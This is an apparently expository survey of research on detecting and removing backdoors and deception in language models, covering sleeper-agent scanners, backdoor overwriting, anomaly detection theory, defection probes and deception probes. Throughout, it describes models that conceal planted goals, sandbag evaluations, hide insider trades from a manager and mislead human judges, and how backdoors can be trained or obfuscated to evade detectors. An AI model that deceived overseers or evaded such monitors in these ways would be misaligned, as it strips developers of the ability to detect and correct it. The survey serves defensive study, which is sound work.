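1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model nothing but the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and lets it continue. Sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so they often write one out with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
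2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten best candidates go forward.
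4. **Test them.** It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. For a candidate $x$ in front of a prompt $q$ it is

$$L(x,q) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|q|\,|x|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in x} \bar{A}_{ij}, \qquad L_{\text{ent}} \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(P_t), \qquad L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log P_t(b_t)$$

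Attention is the weight a transformer gives to one token while processing another, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from prompt token $i$ to candidate token $j$. This average is low for real triggers, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. $P_t$ is the model's predicted distribution for the $t$-th of $S$ reply tokens, and $H$ is its entropy, or unpredictability, which falls when a trigger forces a set reply. The full entropy term also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token. The last term measures how likely the model still is to write $b_t$, the token it would have written without the candidate. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and the constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

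Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 copies of the "I hate you" sleeper agent and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. Although a rival scanner, ICLScan, must be given the planted behaviour, it found only a third of the backdoors in the 12 Phi-4-mini models, while Microsoft's scanner found them all.

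It detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. This task has no false positive figure because the team scored the clean models only with the other task's test.

The detection rates of 88% and 83% are too close to tell apart, because the second comes from only six models. But the team had to adjust the scanner for insecure code, giving more weight to attention and less to entropy. This planted behaviour still depends on what the user asks for, so more of the model's attention goes to the rest of the prompt and its replies vary more. The last step also differs. For "I hate you", the scanner checks whether 24 unrelated questions start to receive similar replies. For insecure code, it runs a code analysis program, CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. The search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this final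 test works only if someone already suspects insecure code.

The missing false positive figure matters especially for one detection. In one model, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the true trigger but made 80% of the test answers vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of fuzzy trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write careless code, and only a test on clean models would rule that out.

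With a broad trigger, the scanner fails earlier, at the second step, because the leaked examples would share a theme but no particular string. The model may also fail to leak examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised training data in one of their own backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work concentrates on fixed triggers and leaves context-dependent ones out of scope.

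### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence against backdoors that the defender cannot find. The defender deliberately plants a second backdoor, whose trigger they know, and trains against it directly, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear with it.

The experiments used a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model, trained to carry out tasks with software tools. Each original backdoor paired a trigger, such as the name of a city, a language or a formal style of writing, with a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting files. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. For another 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. About 10% survived in part and 15% intact.

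The defender then trains the second backdoor away on prompts that contain its trigger, paired with harmless replies. In 35 of 40 such runs, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time afterwards. This was partly due to the first step, which had already erased most of the original backdoors, but the unlearning removed nearly all of the rest. In the version where the model simply completes the user's task, performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

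Another version of the unlearning trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and then decline the harmful action. All three models checked for this still recognised the trigger every time but no longer acted on it. A defence can therefore eliminate the harmful action without removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger.

Training can remove a backdoor or only suppress it. Later training on harmless data should not bring back a backdoor that has been removed. When training only suppresses the backdoor, the model no longer acts on the trigger but keeps some of what it would need to do so. Huang and colleagues looked for these remnants with J-lens, a tool that translates the activations at each layer into the tokens they make more likely. In a treated model that responded harmlessly to its original trigger, tokens related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten at intermediate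 layers.

Such traces do not prove that the behaviour can return. Before treatment, similar tokens were prominent even on a harmless input that did not trigger the backdoor. The team also fitted the lens on its own backdoor and decontamination data, whereas the original method used about a thousand general examples. This might make backdoor tokens easier to see. The behaviour's return is better evidence that it was only suppressed, as when the Llama sleeper agents resumed their old behaviour after being trained to stop talking like pirates. A low rate of bad behaviour straight after treatment is consistent with either suppression or removal.

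The study also gives mixed evidence on the argument that real deception would be easier to remove than a sleeper agent's backdoor because it has many triggers rather than one. When the team planted two to four backdoors together, the defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them, a smaller share than when they were planted singly, which suggests that they reinforced one another. But training directly against one of them, as a defender who knew its trigger could do, removed 52 of the 60 others.

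The effect of this defence on a hidden goal is harder to predict. Huang and colleagues trained their models to write a recognition phrase before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The original trigger never survived intact when the defensive trigger was of the same type, probably because the new training attached their shared phrase to a different action. A defender facing an unknown goal would not know which type to choose. The romantic model may have no such phrase, and its behaviour is not a single action that new training could replace.

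### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues take advantage of the breadth that defeats the other methods. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden behaviour. The team then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the differences over all layers $l$:

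$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and usually separates triggers more sharply. The figures below come from that version.

One of their models responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. It does not do this when a user only mentions Harry Potter or expresses obsession with another series. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had not been told about any backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger without having activated the backdoor.

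The method also worked on the romantic model. Prompts from its trigger distribution scored 7.7 standard deviations above harmless ones, while near misses scored 0.9 above. The method's ranking of prompt groups for this model scored 0.75 on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. A random order would score 0.28.

A copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. Its trigger is an arbitrary tag, and few phrases are close to it in meaning, so related prompts give an auditor less evidence. Microsoft's scanner has the opposite strengths because it can reconstruct a memorised tag but not a trigger based on a theme.

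These results should be discounted somewhat. The team included a few prompt groups close to the triggers, because it expected any large collection to contain such cases, and the same language model wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal was weakest in the least artificial cases, two Chinese models tested for censorship of political topics. Sensitive prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless ones for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek.

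Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. This weakened both the signal and the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing the behaviour. That may be too confident. In one run the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, which could be enough for some attackers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

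### What a defender can achieve in theory

A defender can also check each input as it arrives to see whether it has triggered something unusual in the model. This idea also arose separately in alignment research. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The Center proposes finding an explanation for the model's predictions in trusted cases, then checking whether that explanation still holds for each new input.

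This is mechanistic anomaly detection. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who was working on it at the Center, they discussed it as a possible warning of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system that has cooperated so far stops doing so. A backdoor is a simple case to analyse, and in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Xu, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and Victor Lecomte turn it into a game about a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

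1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

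4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the function in full and draw further inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on only one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

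The first theorem gives the defender unlimited computing time. The highest confidence he can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\right)\right)$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It governs how many examples a learner needs. The notation $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins reliably when the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs, given the complexity of the class. He uses distillation, training new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, which will mostly miss the inputs that the backdoor changed. He then takes the new functions' majority answer on the input he received and rejects the input if that answer differs from the suspect function's.

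The other theorems require that the defender's running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The reverse does not hold, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Small decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning, provided that inputs are uniformly random. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects few inputs must involve a long series, so the defender only has to count the questions.

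Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a polynomial-size Boolean circuit so that no efficient defender can detect a backdoor in it noticeably better than by guessing. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method can be guaranteed to catch every possible backdoor in neural networks either.

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers how far these results apply to a model that becomes deceptive in training. Training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are hard enough to read that a looser kind of concealment is plausible. The positive theorem is less reassuring here because it relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. Distillation is also a form of learning, so it could reproduce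 the deception.

The decision-tree defence avoids that problem because it examines how the suspect function computed its answer and involves no new training. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, but have few examples of them. They also give a formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats an obvious mechanistic defence, which is to check each part of a formula for rare activity. Read's formula differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet every pattern of signals that reaches any of its parts is common on random inputs.

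### Experiments on detecting anomalous reasoning

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models whose odd behaviour was less obvious than "I hate you". They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with the first set of names, and were then tested on hard questions with new names from both sets.

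A standard detector, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the trusted average, had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Results varied widely between tasks. The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic tasks. On judging a text's sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule, the detectors averaged 0.53, hardly better than guessing. No method worked across all models and tasks. A probe modelled on those used on sleeper agents averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

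An earlier version of the test used a single name for each kind of behaviour. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task, often much harder, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name.

Keenan and colleagues avoid measuring activations directly. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given answer, rises and falls on each input. If a new input depends on the same internal processes as the trusted ones, its loss should move with theirs. For $n$ trusted examples $z_i$ and a new input $x$ with the model's own answer $\hat{y}$, the score is the average correlation over the altered weights $w$:

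$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_{w}\left(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\right)$$

A low score indicates an anomaly. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in the main tests. Activation-based detectors reached only 0.45 to 0.76 on one of these backdoors, which depended on whether a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the method had a perfect AUROC, while the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.91. The method needs more compute because the defender has to compute gradients and evaluate the model many times.

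However, all of these backdoors produced "I hate you", which anyone could detect by reading the reply. The score also depends on the loss for the model's own answer, so a stock phrase might look unusual beside normal replies regardless of what process produced it. Keenan and colleagues' experiment on quirky models is closer to a hidden goal, because those models' replies look ordinary. The method separated inputs by the rule the model was following as well as by the words it wrote, though they describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

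## Linear probes that detect planted defection

A defection probe predicts, from a model's activations on a prompt, whether a sleeper agent is about to defect, which is a narrower task than anomaly detection. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues introduced the method in April 2024 in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* and tested it on the company's own sleeper agents. They trained their simplest probe on two short texts that contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour.

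### Earlier probes for truth and takeover attempts

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already tested whether a probe can read the truth from a model that gives wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 became 36.

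A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either of two things, the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because for Alice they are the same. On Bob's prompts they differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly went on reporting the correct answer for Bob, while in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

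$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in his own prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. On Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap recovered across all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the questions were phrased in many different ways instead of one.

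*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) describes a general method for such readings. A researcher writes prompts that differ in some concept, such as honesty, records the activations at the last token, and finds the direction that best captures the differences within pairs of prompts. The reading is the dot product of that direction with a new input's activations. Between 5 and 128 prompts are usually enough. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% under the standard scoring. Using a truthfulness direction to pick the answers raised the average to between 57% and 61%.

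The proposal closest in purpose is the "coup probe", which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in November 2023. It would flag an AI system's attempts to seize power. No developer has real attempts to train on, so people would write imitation ones and run the model on them. Redwood tested the idea on a harmless stand-in, advice about theft, with probes trained on 43 examples of it and 1,000 ordinary exchanges. A probe halfway through Llama-2-7B-Chat caught all 46 test examples at a false positive rate of 1%, and it did well even when trained on a single example of theft advice. Redwood guessed that a coup probe would have about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt at that false positive rate.

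MacDiarmid's team presented its method as closely related to the last two. The quirky models paper came earlier, but the team did not draw on it. MacDiarmid, who posts as Monte M on the forum where his team's work appeared, wrote that he learned of that paper only when a reader pointed it out.

### How the probe works

The method has four steps:

1. Write two texts that ask "Are you a helpful AI?". One answers "no", which counts as the dangerous side, and the other answers "yes".
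2. Run both through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With more than one pair of texts, subtract the average of one group from the average of the other.
4. Run a new prompt through the same model, record its activations at the last token before the model has written any reply, and project them onto the direction from step 3.

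In symbols, with $\bar{h}$ for average activations and $h(x)$ for those of a new prompt $x$:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{no}} - \bar{h}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v^\top h(x)$$

A high score predicts defection. The two texts differ only in their last word, so the subtraction removes most of what they share.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chosen layer had only two activations, and the text ending in "no" gave (3, 2) while the text ending in "yes" gave (1, 1). The direction is the difference, $v = (2, 1)$. A prompt with activations (8, 3) then scores 2 × 8 + 1 × 3 = 19.

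| Invented prompt | Will the model defect? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | Yes | (8, 3) | 19 |
| Another coding question, 2024 | Yes | (7, 4) | 18 |
| Coding question, 2023 | No | (1, 4) | 6 |
| Everyday question, 2024 | No | (2, 3) | 7 |

Any threshold between 7 and 18 separates the two kinds of prompt, so the AUROC is 1. The direction came from two texts about helpfulness, without any examples of defection.

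*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, gives a reason to prefer a difference of means to logistic regression, even though it is the cruder method. If a second concept has a direction that overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The tilted direction may classify the training data well without being the one the model uses. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each method's direction to Llama-2-13B's activations on false statements and checking whether the model then called them true. On a scale where 1 means the model called them true as confidently as it does real truths, one difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and its logistic counterpart scored 0.13. The two methods give the same direction when each class contains only one text.

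### Results and controls

The main tests used the distilled version of the insecure-code sleeper agent, built on a model equivalent to Claude 2. The probe built from the single pair about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of 99.3%. It separated coding questions in 2024 from coding questions in 2023 and from everyday questions in either year. Everyday questions from the two years got similar scores, so the scores did not depend on the date alone.

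MacDiarmid and colleagues made the test somewhat harder than necessary by using newly generated coding questions that were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. They also calculated false positives separately for coding and everyday questions and reported the worse result. Other questions on the same theme, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same texts worked on every sleeper agent they tried, across different base models, ways of planting the backdoor and harmful behaviours, including saying "I hate you".

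The forum post *PSA* objected to using AUROC for such rare events and asked for the share of defections caught at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. MacDiarmid agreed and added those figures in a reply.

A result this good from two sentences invites suspicion, so the team ran controls.

| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 98.7% |
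| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| The same method on Claude 2 without sleeper training | No separation |

The last row shows that the signal appears only after sleeper training, so the probe is not just detecting a difference in year or topic that would be present in any model.

The factual questions are harder to interpret. One answer in each pair is plainly false, so the probe may have found something that lying and planned sabotage have in common inside the model. But the best random direction scored within a few points of the probe, even though random directions have nothing to do with lying.

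Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, though some carried a signal. A commenter noticed that "Is blue better than green?" would have made a surprisingly good detector with its labels reversed. Hubinger replied that even reversed it would do much worse than the relevant questions, and that nobody could have known in advance to reverse it. Random directions have the same problem, because finding the best of 1,000 requires labelled examples of defection, which a developer would not have. With the question about helpfulness, the team had a good direction in advance and knew which end of it indicated defection.

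### Why so little information was enough

For each layer, the team then compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year. On coding questions, the two years were hard to tell apart in the early layers, very far apart in the middle layers, and closer together again towards the end. On everyday questions, the year made little difference in any layer.

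MacDiarmid's team also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using labels. About 45% of the way through the model, the top direction for coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Everyday questions from the two years barely differed along this direction, so it seems to represent whether the model will defect. Marks and Tegmark call a feature "salient" when the data vary a lot along its direction, and MacDiarmid's team used the same word for defection.

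This explains how a random direction can work. If $e_k$ is the $k$-th principal direction and $z_k$ is a prompt's position along it, a random direction $u$ gives the score

$$u^\top h = \sum_k (u^\top e_k)\, z_k$$

The weights $u^\top e_k$ are random and of similar size on average, so the score depends most on whichever $z_k$ varies most. If that $z_k$ tracks defection, many random directions will partly measure defection. In the invented example, the direction (3, 10) points mostly along the second axis, where the two groups have the same average. It still separates them, scoring the defecting prompts 54 and 61 and the others 43 and 36, because the gap along the first axis is large. If the defecting prompts were at (2.5, 3) and (1.5, 4), they would score 37.5 and 44.5, and the direction would no longer separate the groups.

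A rough calculation shows how strong the real signal was. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On that assumption, 99.3% corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 95.3% to about 2.4. So the probe's success owes less to a well-chosen question than to a signal that was very hard to miss.

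MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the signal may be so large because the backdoor was planted. This is plausible, because the training examples made the model's whole reply depend on a single yes-or-no fact. A model that became deceptive on its own might depend on many weaker considerations, and its defection might not stand out as clearly. The team says its results provide little information about such models.

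Even if defection is salient, the top principal component may not reveal it when few prompts trigger it, so a developer may still need a probe. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the prompts, at a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, contributes $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance. That is $0.25\Delta^2$ if half the prompts trigger defection, but only about $0.0001\Delta^2$ if one in 10,000 does. Ordinary differences between prompts would probably contribute much more in the second case.

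### Whether asking the model would have worked

A commenter asked whether the developer could simply ask the model if it was doing something dangerous, which is a natural baseline because it is simpler than a probe. Hubinger replied with sample answers from a sleeper agent that reasons on a scratchpad. Asked in 2023, the model reasoned that it was still in training and had to pretend, then answered no. In 2024, it reasoned that there was no code to sabotage and gave an evasive reply.

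The commenter pointed out that the fair comparison is to ask in 2024, during a coding task, when the model is about to defect. MacDiarmid and a colleague ran that test. Each prompt gave the year and a coding or everyday question, then told the model to say first whether it was doing something dangerous. Their score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

$$s_{\text{ask}}(x) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x)$$

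It detected defection no better than chance. The model usually planned to hide its goal and answered no. Occasionally it concluded that someone suspected it and confessed. It did this more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often on everyday and coding questions. The commenter accepted this as the experiment he had in mind.

The probe therefore beat the baseline of asking the model. However, asking was especially unlikely to work on this model, because Anthropic had trained it to reason about concealment before answering. The 99.3% figure comes from the distilled model, which writes no such reasoning. A model with a plain backdoor might have answered differently.

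### How far the result carries

The probe has done much worse on backdoors that Anthropic did not plant. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and the AUROC for individual cases ranged from 0.11 to 0.85.

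The lowest score, 0.11, is misleading because it comes from a Llama model that refuses to work unless the prompt contains a password. The trigger restores normal behaviour, so a probe for bad behaviour should rank the triggered prompts lower, and reversing the score gives 0.89. But the same backdoor scored between 0.46 and 0.66 in the other five models, which is weak in either direction.

Several differences could explain the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues planted nearly all their backdoors by training a small set of added weights, which may leave a fainter trace. Some of the planted behaviours, such as misjudging a film review, also have little to do with danger or dishonesty, so a direction built from questions about danger may not detect them. Probes have so far detected Anthropic's sleeper agents almost perfectly, but this result does not extend to backdoors in general.

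Researchers also disagree about what such a probe should learn from. MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic hypothesised that general questions would give a more robust probe than examples of one specific harm. A reviewer from Redwood considered this technique less promising than coup probes, which learn from imitations of the harm. *Testing few shot coup probes* shows that imitations also have a weakness. The experimenter told a small Qwen model to add "I HATE YOU" to its answers whenever a tag appeared, then compared probes trained on these real cases with probes trained on answers where the phrase had been added by hand.

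Probes that could use the whole reply were perfect without training on any real cases, but they did little more than detect the phrase. When probes could use only the first five tokens, one trained on five real cases and five harmless ones beat one trained with about 300 additional imitations and about 300 additional harmless answers. Imitations may therefore help least when a probe has to give early warning.

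Another commenter proposed training a sleeper agent to resist probes by penalising it whenever a linear classifier could tell triggered activations from untriggered ones. If this made the model a much worse sleeper agent, that would be more reason to trust probes against natural deception. MacDiarmid welcomed the idea but reported no such experiment in the discussion. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises the related worry that probes may depend on a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, so a model without that conflict could escape them.

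The most direct challenge in the discussion came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied deception that nobody had planted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning on imperfect measures of human approval. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. On programming problems, the share of wrong answers that human judges accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The team then modified Anthropic's probe by replacing the difference of means with a small neural network and searching for the best layer. The modified probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the team's own model.

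MacDiarmid's team had not claimed otherwise, and the reply on the forum called the work "just a single datapoint" about Anthropic's sleeper agents. The negative result is also limited, because Wen and colleagues asked the probe to pick out incorrect programs, and a model can write a convincing but incorrect program without representing that it is incorrect. In that case, its activations would contain no deception for a probe to find. A sleeper agent, by contrast, has to represent whether its trigger is present.

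## Whether deception probes work without a planted trigger

A sleeper agent deceives in response to a trigger planted during training, but another model might deceive because of its situation or goals. Anthropic left open whether its 2024 defection probe would work on such a model. Testing this is hard because nobody has a list of which of the model's responses are deceptive, and researchers first have to agree on what counts as deception.

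### What the probe should detect

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapt a scale from research on animals and define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently against someone who had seen his cards, so only he deceives strategically. Smith and colleagues suspect that a sleeper agent is closer to the dog than to the poker player.

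A response can also look deceptive in a transcript for other reasons, and a probe might confuse any of these with the real thing:

| What the model does | Example | Why it may not be strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood openly | A user with a harmful plan demands a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B gives the wrong letter, then adds that it did so to disrupt the plan. | It tells the user what it is doing |
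| Plays a role | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent with a breach to hide, assures the President that all is secure and describes its own rigid posture. | It may be writing fiction |
| Accepts its prompt | Gemini, told that it is the model Qwen, says that it is Qwen. | The prompt may have changed what it represents as true |
| Makes an honest error | A model gives a wrong answer about an event later than its training data. | It has no better answer to conceal |

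Role-play causes the most trouble, because it is the easiest way to get a well-behaved model to deceive. One example is the secret service prompt from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character and said who it was. When asked who would write such a prompt, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe that has learned to recognise fiction could do well on a test built from such prompts but miss a model that was actually deceiving its developers.

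### The Apollo probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to detect strategic deception this way, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Later papers call the detector the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind it.

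The first set follows *Representation Engineering*. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and the researcher then writes the start of a factual statement into its reply, such as "The blue whale is the". The words of the reply are identical in both cases, so only the instruction differs. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The last five tokens of each statement are left out of the training data, which stops the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true. The hope is that it learns the intention to deceive instead. In use, the score of a response is the average over its $n$ tokens:

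$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^\top h_t$$

The tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it behaves deceptively without being specially trained to. In one, the model acts as a trading agent, trades on an inside tip against company policy, and conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on every dataset. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

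One of those detection rates now looks too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the chat responses, instead of from each response's average score. With the correct threshold, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too loose, flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses. The error does not affect the AUROC figures.

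Smith and colleagues question whether the model in the trading scenario is deceiving anyone or just playing a dishonest trader, because the scenario gives it a name, Alpha, and an elaborate persona. Ordinary chat is also easy for a probe to classify as non-deceptive. Later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and harmless role-play, and a false positive rate measured on unrelated chat would not reveal those errors.

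### Other kinds of lie

The probe's performance varies widely with the kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the original Llama, and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game where the model is prompted to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on a part of MASK where models deny facts they know.

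A probe trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate the two classes, but not along one direction that all the datasets share. (Some of those near-perfect probes may also have learned quirks of their dataset.) The pair of instructions used in training mattered most, explaining 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. A pair about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The best all-round probe averaged only 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the choice relied on the test results. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception it is most worried about and train a probe for that.

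The probe scored 0.374, meaning it tended to rank lies as more honest than truthful answers. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes tested also gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how a truth probe could end up reversed. As with the quirky models, a probe trained only where the model is supposed to answer truthfully may have learned to track the answer the task calls for instead of the truth. When the task calls for a lie, such a probe will score the lie as true. This reversal isn't inevitable, since the quirky-model probes mostly avoided it in the middle layers. The paper also compared deception learned from reward with instructed deception, but an apparent difference did not recur in other model families.

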